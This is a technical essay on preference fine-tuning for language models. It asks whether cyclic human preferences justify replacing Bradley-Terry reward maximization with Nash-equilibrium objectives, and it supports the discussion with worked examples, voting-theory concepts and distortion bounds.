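# Whether intransitive human preferences justify game-theoretic preference fine-tuning

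## The two training objectives and what each assumes about preferences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers show people pairs of the model's responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model to write more of what people choose. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to give each response a numerical score, then trains the model to score highly. Newer methods drop the score and treat training as a game in which one version of the model plays against another and wins when people prefer its response. The goal is a version that no opponent beats. Researchers who propose these methods often justify them by claiming that human preferences run in circles, so that people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which one score per response cannot represent. The limit on scores follows from arithmetic,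 but whether human preferences run in circles is an empirical question, and defining what would count as evidence takes some care.

Consider three responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is two plain sentences, B adds an analogy, and C is a full page that also covers sunsets. People called labelers see two responses at a time and pick one. Some developers replace the labelers with a language model, called an LLM judge. Both training methods start from the preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly drawn labeler prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. With no ties, P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to 1. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and a share q, left open for now, prefers A to C.

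| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | q |
| B | 40% | – | 70% |
| C | 100% − q | 30% | – |

### Scores and reward maximization

The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives every response a score r(x, y) and ties the win rates to differences between scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

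This assumption is stronger than it looks because the logistic function σ makes odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at about 2.33 to 1, so A must beat C at 3.5 to 1, which makes q about 78%. Any other value of q contradicts the model, even if it is plausible.

In practice the score comes from a neural network, the reward model, which takes the prompt and one response as input. Developers fit it to a set of labels by minimizing

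Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where y⁺ is the response that the labeler chose and y⁻ the one the labeler rejected. Each term is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, and grows when the scores have the order wrong. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels if the Bradley-Terry model is true. If the model is false the procedure still returns scores, and nothing in the scores themselves gives the failure away.

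The second step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Reward maximization means choosing the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and τ is the penalty's weight. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. In the example, with q at 78%, the scores are about 1.25 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C. If the reference model gives all three equal probability and τ is 1, the trained policy answers with A 51% of the time, B 34% and C 15%. At τ = 0.1, it answers with A 98% of the time. Reward maximization can therefore produce a mixed policy,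 one that gives several responses positive probability for the same prompt, but the mixing comes from the penalty and decreases as τ shrinks.

### The Nash objective

The alternative works on the preference function directly. For two policies, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a labeler prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set the goal of finding

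π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The max-min objective selects the policy that does best against its own worst opponent, meaning the opponent that beats it most often. Whatever the win rates are, the selected policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. P(π ≻ π′) is an average, so it is linear in the probabilities that make up π and, separately, in those that make up π′. For a game of that kind with finitely many responses, the theorem implies that max-min and min-max have the same value, v. Both players choose from the same policies and their win rates add up to 1, so swapping their roles turns min-max into 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

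Such a policy is called a Nash policy, after the Nash equilibrium, because when both players use it, neither gains by switching. The same idea is called a maximal lottery in voting theory, where Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras and to Fishburn, and a von Neumann winner in work on learning from comparisons. Implementations usually add a KL penalty here too, which grows as each player's policy moves away from the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

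This argument's only assumption about preferences is that the two win rates in a pair add up to 1, so preferences can be cyclic or transitive. Training this way does require an estimate of P that takes both responses as input. A general preference model is a learned preference function that can represent cycles.

### Cycles and transitivity on one table

A cycle is a set of three or more responses in which each is preferred to the next and the last is preferred to the first. Preferences are intransitive if they contain at least one cycle. In the table, A beats B and B beats C, so there is a cycle if q, the open entry for how often A beats C, is below 50%. Weak stochastic transitivity rules this out by requiring that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time, so q must be at least 50%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires q to be at least as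 high as the larger of the other two rates, which is 70% here. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adopts the strong version as its general principle for ranking models.

Two more terms come from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses.

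| q | Transitivity | Condorcet winner | Borda scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | strong (and Bradley-Terry) | A | 69%, 55%, 26% |
| 55% | weak only | A | 57.5%, 55%, 37.5% |
| 30% | cycle | none | 45%, 55%, 50% |

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) orders the conditions from strictest to loosest: Bradley-Terry, strong stochastic transitivity, moderate stochastic transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity, and no assumption at all. Each condition implies those after it. In the table, Bradley-Terry allows only one value of q, while strong transitivity allows any value from 70% up, moderate from 60% up, and weak from 50% up.

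No set of scores can reproduce the last row. Because A beats B more than half the time, A must have the higher score. Likewise, B must score above C, and C above A, which would put A above itself. This contradiction arises whenever a higher score means a better than even chance of winning, so replacing the logistic function with another increasing one, or the reward model with a larger network, does not help.

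The fitting procedure finds a compromise for such data. Suppose q is 30% and all three pairs are labeled equally often. The best-fitting scores then rank B first, C second and A last, the same order as the Borda scores. They imply that 57% of labelers prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B. For the same preferences, the Nash policy answers with A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, and it wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three. Any single response wins less than half the time in its least favorable matchup. Even B, the safest of the three, loses to A 60% of the time.

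A poor Bradley-Terry fit does not by itself show that preferences are cyclic. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a buyer choosing between four cars that do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, with comfort falling in the same order. A car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometers per liter always wins; otherwise comfort decides, with some randomness. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. The lower-numbered car is always the favorite, so there is no cycle, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these rates. The first two rates require the score gap between cars 1 and 2 to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between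 cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but the last two rates require it to be smaller. The paper also cites experiments published between 1959 and 1997 in which score-based models fitted people's choices badly, while strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles, generally held up. These results are evidence against Bradley-Terry and, if anything, against cycles too.

### Where a cycle can come from

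One person's preferences can be intransitive. Imagine a labeler who prefers the shorter of two responses unless the longer one is much more complete. Responses A, B and C run from shortest to longest, and each is a little more complete than the one before. The labeler prefers A to B and B to C because they are shorter, but prefers C to A because A leaves too much out. The labeler would give the same three answers if asked again. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review, describes the general mechanism as different attributes dominating different comparisons.

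Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every labeler has a complete and consistent ranking. In the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century example, applied here to labelers, there are three equal groups. The first ranks the responses A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of labelers then prefer A to B (the first and third groups), two thirds prefer B to C (the first and second), and two thirds prefer C to A (the second and third). The preference function records only these totals, so it is cyclic. Both training objectives take the totals as input, so neither can distinguish this population from one in which every labeler chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two thirds.

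The remaining source is labeling error. Shah and colleagues model each observed label as the true probability plus noise, and noisy labels can form a cycle even when the true rates do not. In the first row of the table above, Bradley-Terry holds exactly, but with one label per pair, the three labels form a cycle about 19% of the time. If labelers were indifferent and chose at random, the figure would be 25%, so a raw count of cyclic triples means little without a baseline. More labels per pair make accidental cycles rarer. If labelers make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, and less than half the time, their mistakes alone do not put a cycle into the preference function, because every win rate moves toward 50% and none crosses it.

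Policies can also beat one another in a cycle even when preferences among responses are transitive. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins, so the Nash policy is to always answer 9. Yet a policy that draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9 beats one that draws evenly from 1, 6 and 8 in five of the nine pairings. The second beats a policy that draws evenly from 3, 5 and 7 by the same margin, and the third beats the first. A cycle among three chatbots on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that preferences between responses are intransitive.

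### The justification and what it needs

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model can represent non-transitive preferences, while a reward model cannot because it assigns each response a single score. They call the question of whether people have such preferences "a subject of longstanding research", citing Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments among other work. They add that aggregate preferences may be non-transitive even if every individual's preferences are transitive, and give a version of Condorcet's example. The example shows that majority cycles are possible, but not how common they are.

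Later papers repeat the point with varying confidence. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call imposed transitivity a decisive disadvantage of score-based models and think it "quite possible" that cycles occur. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, criticize Bradley-Terry for overlooking the complexity of population preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the Nash objective to image generators, says intransitive preferences "can arise in practice". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states without qualification that "Human preferences exhibit cycles", then presents Munos and colleagues' method as the formal treatment.

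Munos and colleagues give two arguments for the Nash objective that do not depend on cycles. Whenever Bradley-Terry fails, with or without a cycle, fitted scores depend on which responses developers happened to compare. They also show that even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, maximizing scores and maximizing win rates can produce different policies if the policy is constrained. Their further argument, that a Nash policy better reflects the diversity of human preferences, does depend on cycles, since the population in their illustration has cyclic majority preferences.

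For intransitivity to justify the change of objective, four things have to be true.

1. Cycles exist in the preference function, in people's own choices or in majorities, and are more than an accident of noisy labels.
2. They involve responses that the policy would actually produce. If some response beats all the others, the Nash policy without a KL penalty puts all its probability there, and a cycle among the losers makes no difference to it.
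3. They change the trained policy. The KL penalty holds both kinds of policy near the same reference model, and a small cycle may leave the two almost identical.
4. The change is an improvement by some standard other than the Nash objective itself. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons by definition, so that property cannot also serve as the evidence that people are better off with it.

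## When the two objectives choose different policies

A preference cycle is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two objectives to lead to different policies. The outcome depends on whether the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, how strong the KL penalty is, whether some response beats all the others, and which pairs the labelers compared. The examples below use a single prompt, so the formulas omit x.

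### Bradley-Terry preferences without a penalty

If Bradley-Terry holds exactly and there is no KL penalty, the two objectives choose the same policy. The expected score is an average over responses, so the policy that maximizes it always gives the highest-scoring response. That response is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the others more than half the time, because σ of a positive score gap is above one half. Any policy that sometimes gives a different response loses to the policy that always gives the winner, so the Nash policy always gives the winner too. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem for preferences without ties, where no pair of responses splits the labelers exactly in half.

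### Bradley-Terry preferences with a penalty

Adding the penalty ends the agreement, even though preferences are still perfectly transitive. Let β be the penalty's weight in reward maximization and τ its weight in the Nash objective. The two need separate names because β trades the penalty against points of score and τ trades it against probability of winning. In this notation, the reward-maximizing policy given in the previous section is

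π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". It has this form because at the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore have the same value for every response.

In the penalized game of Munos and colleagues, a player using π against an opponent using π′ receives

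P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

For a fixed opponent the last term is a constant. What remains is the problem just solved, with P(y ≻ π′), the chance that y beats a response drawn from π′, in place of the score r(y). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides of this equation, but with two responses it is easy to solve. Suppose the reference model gives responses a and b equal probability, a scores 4 points more than b, and β = τ = 1. Reward maximization makes a more likely than b by a factor of e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Under the Nash policy, the log-odds of a over b are P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π). Each response wins half the time against itself, and a beats b with probability σ(4), about 0.982. The difference is therefore σ(4) − 1/2, about 0.482, whatever π is, and the odds are e^0.482, about 1.6 to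 1.

The Nash odds are much lower because win rates lie between 0 and 1, while scores have no upper limit. At τ = 1, preferences can move the Nash odds between two responses by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, from the reference model's odds.

With two responses, the difference is only one of scale, since lowering τ to about 0.12 also brings the Nash odds to 55 to 1. With three responses that have scores of 8, 4 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, changing τ can't remove the difference.

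| Policy | Score 8 | Score 4 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization, β = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Nash objective, τ = 0.12 | 96.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Reward maximization makes the middle response 55 times as likely as the worst one, compared with 1.3 times under the Nash objective. The opponent almost always plays the best response, and the other two almost always lose to it, so their win rates are nearly equal. No value of τ reproduces the reward-maximizing policy here, because equal score gaps give equal odds ratios under reward maximization but unequal ones under the Nash objective.

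Munos and colleagues make the same point with a hard constraint. Their three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy with the highest expected score, about 0.73, gives the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet it beats this mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons. The mixture has a higher average because one of its responses has a very large score, but a very large score adds little to a win rate that is already close to 1.

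So when two training runs with the same data and reference model produce different policies, the difference alone is not a sign of cyclic preferences.

### Consistent majorities that Bradley-Terry does not fit

Even without a penalty, the objectives can disagree if majorities are consistent but their sizes do not fit Bradley-Terry. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, ask five people to rank three colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

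| Win rate of | against red | against green | against blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

Blue beats red, red beats green, and blue beats green, so there is no cycle and blue is the Condorcet winner. The Nash policy always answers blue. Bradley-Terry doesn't fit these preferences. Blue beats red at odds of 1.5 to 1 and red beats green unanimously, so the model implies that blue beats green unanimously, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1. Strong stochastic transitivity fails for the same reason.

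If labelers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Red scores highest because its unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue. Reward maximization without a penalty therefore always answers red, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

The scores come out in this order because fitting Bradley-Terry ranks responses by Borda score. Let w_ij be the actual share of labelers who prefer response i to response j, with the same number of labels for each pair. The derivative of the fitting loss with respect to the score r_i is proportional to

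− Σ_j [w_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)].

At the minimum this is zero for every i, so each response's average win rate under the fitted model equals its actual average win rate, even if the model's predictions for individual opponents are wrong. In the example, the model predicts that red beats green 82% of the time and blue 58% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average is 70%, the same as the average of the true win rates. Of two responses, the one with the higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any common opponent, and so a higher predicted average. Since the predicted and actual averages are equal, the scores rank the responses by their actual averages, which are the Borda scores.

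Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for populations whose labels depend on some "hidden context", such as who the labeler is or what the labeler was told to look for. A Borda score counts how many alternatives a response beats but doesn't measure how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, a minority of low-income students care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives them too little weight. The Nash objective has the same limitation because it also uses only win rates. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every preference-learning objective implicitly applies some voting rule, and that the standard one can miss a Condorcet winner.

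Without green, both objectives would choose blue, which beats red 60% to 40%. Including green in the comparisons switches the reward-maximizing choice to red, even though nobody prefers green to red and everyone's preference between red and blue stays the same. Reward maximization therefore violates what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy would give red a probability near 1 only if the KL penalty were negligible. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the fitted scores produce red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. It is also debatable whether blue is the better answer, since two of the five people rank it last. But if it is, the case for the Nash objective here rests on the poor fit of Bradley-Terry, not on cycles.

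### Cyclic majorities

Liu and colleagues call a set of scores consistent with preferences if the response that a majority prefers always has the higher score, whatever the size of the majority. They show, again assuming no ties, that such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle. If there is a cycle, a response would have to score above itself, which is the contradiction from the previous section. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others, because if every response lost to another, following the losses would eventually lead back to a response already visited, forming a cycle. We can then give the unbeaten response the top score and repeat the process with the rest to assign the lower scores.

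By this definition, the scores blue 3, red 2 and green 1 represent the color preferences, but fitting Bradley-Terry to the labels does not find them. A reward model can therefore fail because no suitable scores exist, which requires a cycle, or because the fitting procedure misses them, which can happen without one.

The condition for a mixed policy is different. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy without a penalty always gives a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If the Nash policy always gives y, then no response beats y, so without ties y must beat every other response. Preferences without a Condorcet winner always contain a cycle, so a mixed Nash policy implies a cycle. A cycle does not imply a mixed Nash policy, as their example with four responses shows.

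| Win rate of | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ | against y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 51% | 46% | 47% | 48.0% |
| y₂ | 49% | – | 51% | 48% | 49.3% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | – | 49% | 50.7% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | – | 52.0% |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three, so the Nash policy always gives y₄. The averages, which are not part of the original example, show that y₄ also has the highest Borda score, so reward maximization chooses it too when every pair is compared equally often. Both objectives therefore choose the same policy, even though the preferences are intransitive and no set of scores can represent them.

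For a cycle to produce a mixed Nash policy, it has to sit at the top, with no response that beats everything in it. Munos and colleagues describe a population of this kind. It has three types of people, each with one firm opinion and no preference on the other two pairs:

- type 1, a share 1/3 − ε of the population, always prefers y₂ to y₁;
- type 2, a share 1/3 + ε/2, always prefers y₁ to y₃;
- type 3, also a share 1/3 + ε/2, always prefers y₃ to y₂.

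People with no preference choose each response half the time. A type's share therefore adds half of itself to the 50% starting point for its pair, and the margins, meaning the win rates minus one half, are

- y₂ over y₁: a = 1/6 − ε/2;
- y₁ over y₃: b = 1/6 + ε/4;
- y₃ over y₂: c = 1/6 + ε/4.

For small ε all three are positive, so the preferences form a cycle. The Nash policy must give each response positive probability. Against it, every response must break even, since an opponent could exploit one that did better, and a response that did worse would not deserve any probability. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, this means

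- for y₁: b·p₃ = a·p₂;
- for y₂: a·p₁ = c·p₃;
- for y₃: c·p₂ = b·p₁.

The solution is p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = c : b : a, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2 for both y₁ and y₂, and 1/3 − ε for y₃. The same rule gives the 40%, 40% and 20% in the previous section's cyclic example.

Under reward maximization, the policy always gives the answer with the highest score. The average win rates are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃, so the policy always gives y₁ if ε is slightly positive and y₂ if ε is slightly negative. When ε moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the share of type 1 shifts by two percentage points and the policy switches completely from y₁ to y₂, while the probabilities in the Nash policy move by at most two points. At ε = 0 the scores are equal, and Maura-Rivero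 and colleagues point out that in a similar tie, randomness in training would favor one response for no good reason.

Munos and colleagues base their diversity argument on this example, and add that the Nash policy is less sensitive to the makeup of the population. That second claim holds for unpenalized policies, but a moderate penalty removes most of the jump. For small ε, the fitted scores of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are about ε, −ε and 0. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, reward maximization gives y₁ 37% of the time, y₂ 30% and y₃ 33%. The policy gives the same answer almost always only if β is well below ε.

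The claim about diversity is weaker than it looks, because the Nash policy gives several answers but does not represent each group in proportion to its size. Type 1's favorite is y₂, the only response that people of this type ever firmly prefer to another. When type 1 becomes rarer, the policy gives y₂ more often. It gives y₃ less often, although y₃ is the favorite of type 3, which has grown. The probabilities match the sizes of the three groups but are assigned to the wrong responses, because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two responses.

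When a top cycle has more than three responses, the Nash policy may assign some of them no probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy stays within the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. They also present a cycle of four responses in which the unique Nash policy assigns probability one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

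### The choice of pairs to compare

The Borda result assumed equal numbers of labels for all pairs, but developers usually sample responses from a language model, so common responses appear in more comparisons. Munos and colleagues prove that if both responses in a pair come from a distribution μ, the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against μ. The scores then rank responses by P(y ≻ μ), so they depend on the sampled responses when Bradley-Terry fails.

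The color example shows how much this can matter. Let g be the share of green among the sampled responses. Then

P(red ≻ μ) − P(blue ≻ μ) = 0.5g − 0.1,

so red scores higher than blue if green makes up more than 20% of the sample, and blue scores higher if it makes up less. The relative frequency of red and blue does not matter. The reward-maximizing answer therefore depends on how often the sampling model produces an answer that nobody ranks first. A preference function has no such dependence in principle, because the share of people who prefer red to blue is the same however often the pair comes up. Munos and colleagues add that with limited data a learned preference model will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

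Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze the same effect in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. IPO maximizes the average win rate against the sampling distribution μ, minus a KL penalty, so its solution also depends on P(y ≻ μ). They prove that with three or more responses, some transitive preferences allow the choice of μ to put the best response in any position except last. They also prove that if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, every sampling distribution gives the right order. Under strong transitivity a better response does at least as well against every opponent, so no reweighting of opponents can put it behind. The same reasoning applies to Bradley-Terry fitting. Reward maximization can go wrong without a cycle when preferences satisfy weak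 but not strong transitivity, as the color preferences do.

Chen and colleagues show that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, there is some sampling distribution under which the fitted reward model ranks that winner first. The distributions in their proof sample responses that people like more often, which is roughly what a developer gets by collecting new comparisons from a partly trained model. If training makes green rare, a reward model fitted to the new comparisons will rank blue first.

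Repeated rounds of IPO on fresh comparisons may not settle when preferences form a cycle. Chen and colleagues study three responses that beat each other in a symmetric cycle. Giving each response a third of the time is a fixed point, but it can be unstable. Their formula implies that the policy circles this point without settling if the penalty's weight is below about 0.1, assuming two-thirds majorities, a fixed reference model and comparisons drawn only from the current policy. Each round trains against the previous policy, so the new policy moves toward whatever beats the previous one. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and they prove that it converges to the penalized equilibrium.

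### One label per pair, and majority labels

Reward maximization has a defense against the charge that it misses Condorcet winners. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that developers rarely pay for more than one label per pair. If labelers compare every pair of responses to a prompt exactly once, each win rate in the data is 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score is its number of wins. A response that won all its comparisons has the most wins, so reward fitting ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues prove this, along with a matching result for full rankings, and suggest that it explains why RLHF works well in practice.

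The theorem concerns the winner in the labels, which may not be the winner in the population. In the color example, if a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, since it always beats green. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the fitted scores are equal. By the theorem, reward fitting finds the winner in the labels whenever there is one, but that winner is more often red than blue. If one person labels all three pairs, blue comes first 60% of the time, but only because the labels then record that person's ranking.

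How well real data meet the assumption of complete comparisons depends on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues cite the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair, or 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. But one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, and its winner is that person's favorite. Xiao and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, labelers don't have to give a strict ranking. Some public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they meet the assumption trivially, and a single label decides the winner.

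Neither kind of dataset contains comparisons for all the responses the policy can write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a short list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data. A reward model has to score unlabeled responses, and it does so by treating them like similar labeled ones.

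This generalization undermines the defense further. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers reward models that compute a response's score from a list of its features. Responses with the same features must get the same score, so the model in effect fits win rates averaged over all pairs with matching features. If many prompts have a red-like, a green-like and a blue-like response, single labels of 0% or 100% average out to something near 40%, 60% and 100%, and the Borda order returns. Dong and colleagues show that richer features reduce this pooling but can also expose cycles that no score can fit. The guarantee for single labels therefore applies only to a model that can score every response separately, which a model that generalizes across responses cannot do.

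Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy for cases where several people label the same pair. The developer replaces their labels with one majority label and fits Bradley-Terry to the majority labels. The resulting scores rank responses by how many others they beat by majority. This is Copeland's rule in voting theory, so Xiao and colleagues call the method Copeland RLHF. Among the colors, blue has two majority wins, red has one and green has none, so reward maximization chooses blue, as the Nash objective does. A score-based method can therefore remove the disagreement between the two objectives when majority preferences contain no cycle.

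Xiao and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs many more labels. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a developer needs about 65 labels on that pair for a 95% chance that most of the labels favor the response most people prefer.

Copeland RLHF does not help when the top responses form a cycle. In the three-type population, each response has exactly one majority win, so all scores are equal for any small ε. The policy no longer jumps, but the equal scores also do not move it away from the reference model. The Nash objective, by contrast, uses the sizes of the majorities to choose a particular mixture.

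The guarantee also weakens when the reward model cannot assign scores freely. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when labelers compare all pairs equally often and some weighting of the features would match that ranking. Fitting to majority labels fixes this, but any such linear rule that uses only majority labels will sometimes rank a response above one that every labeler prefers to it.

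## Whether the Nash policy is the better answer when people disagree

A Nash policy is unbeaten by definition, so researchers need some other standard to show that people are better off with it. They have used the average benefit to users and a set of properties that voting theorists look for in a fair voting rule. The main results under both standards hold whether or not preferences contain a cycle.

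### Average utility and distortion

Suppose each person gets some utility from each response, between 0 for a worthless response and 1 for an ideal one. An obvious goal is to find the policy with the highest average utility across people. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from users who disagree, defends this goal with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by the axioms of expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must maximize the sum of individual utilities.

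Labels record choices and not utilities, so a training method may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by a method's distortion, a concept from voting theory:

distortion = (highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the method's policy),

for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that in some population the method delivers only a third of the average utility it could have delivered.

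The bounds depend on how people turn utilities into choices. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person with utilities u prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))). Each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a shared η that sets how closely choices track utility. At η = 4.6, a person picks a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. The population need not fit Bradley-Terry, because it mixes people with different utilities. Gölz and colleagues also assume a single prompt and a policy that can be any distribution over responses. They replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, and prove the two versions equivalent.

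With unlimited labels, the bounds are as follows, where D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is roughly η/2 when η is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | at most D(η)², and at least about η when η is large | grows at least exponentially in η |
| Nash objective | D(η) | D(η) |
| Best possible with one label per person | D(η) | D(η) |

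Without a KL limit, reward maximization always gives the response with the highest Borda score, so the first entry is also the bound for the Borda rule. At η = 4.6, D(η) is about 2.3, so the Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the achievable average utility in every population. Reward maximization without a KL limit guarantees 18%.

### Why the Nash bound is better

The proof for the Nash objective is short. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy. The logistic function is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides, which gives a bound on win rates in terms of utilities:

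P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π′)).

Here L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The argument doesn't require knowing which policy π′ is. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted opponent, including π′, so the left side is at least zero, and U(π′)/U(π) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η).

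Reward maximization allows no such direct comparison. Its top response has the best average win rate against the sampled responses, so the proof has to compare that response with the sample and then the sample with the best response, losing a factor of D(η) at each step. With a KL limit, even this weaker guarantee fails.

Gölz and colleagues show the failure with three responses, a, b and c. At η = 4.6, the following numbers fit their construction.

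| Response | Utility to 95% of people | Utility to 5% of people | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose c makes up 98% of the sampled responses and a and b 1% each. Nearly every label on a or b then comes from a comparison with c. Because b does slightly better than a against c, b gets a higher score. This mistake matters only if the policy can't give c. Suppose the reference model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, and the KL limit lets the policy choose freely between a and b but not reach c. Reward maximization then gives b almost every time, while the Nash policy gives a, which beats b 70% of the time and has four times the average utility. At η = 10, if the sample is lopsided enough, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough to cause the same failure,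 and the ratio of utilities is about 500.

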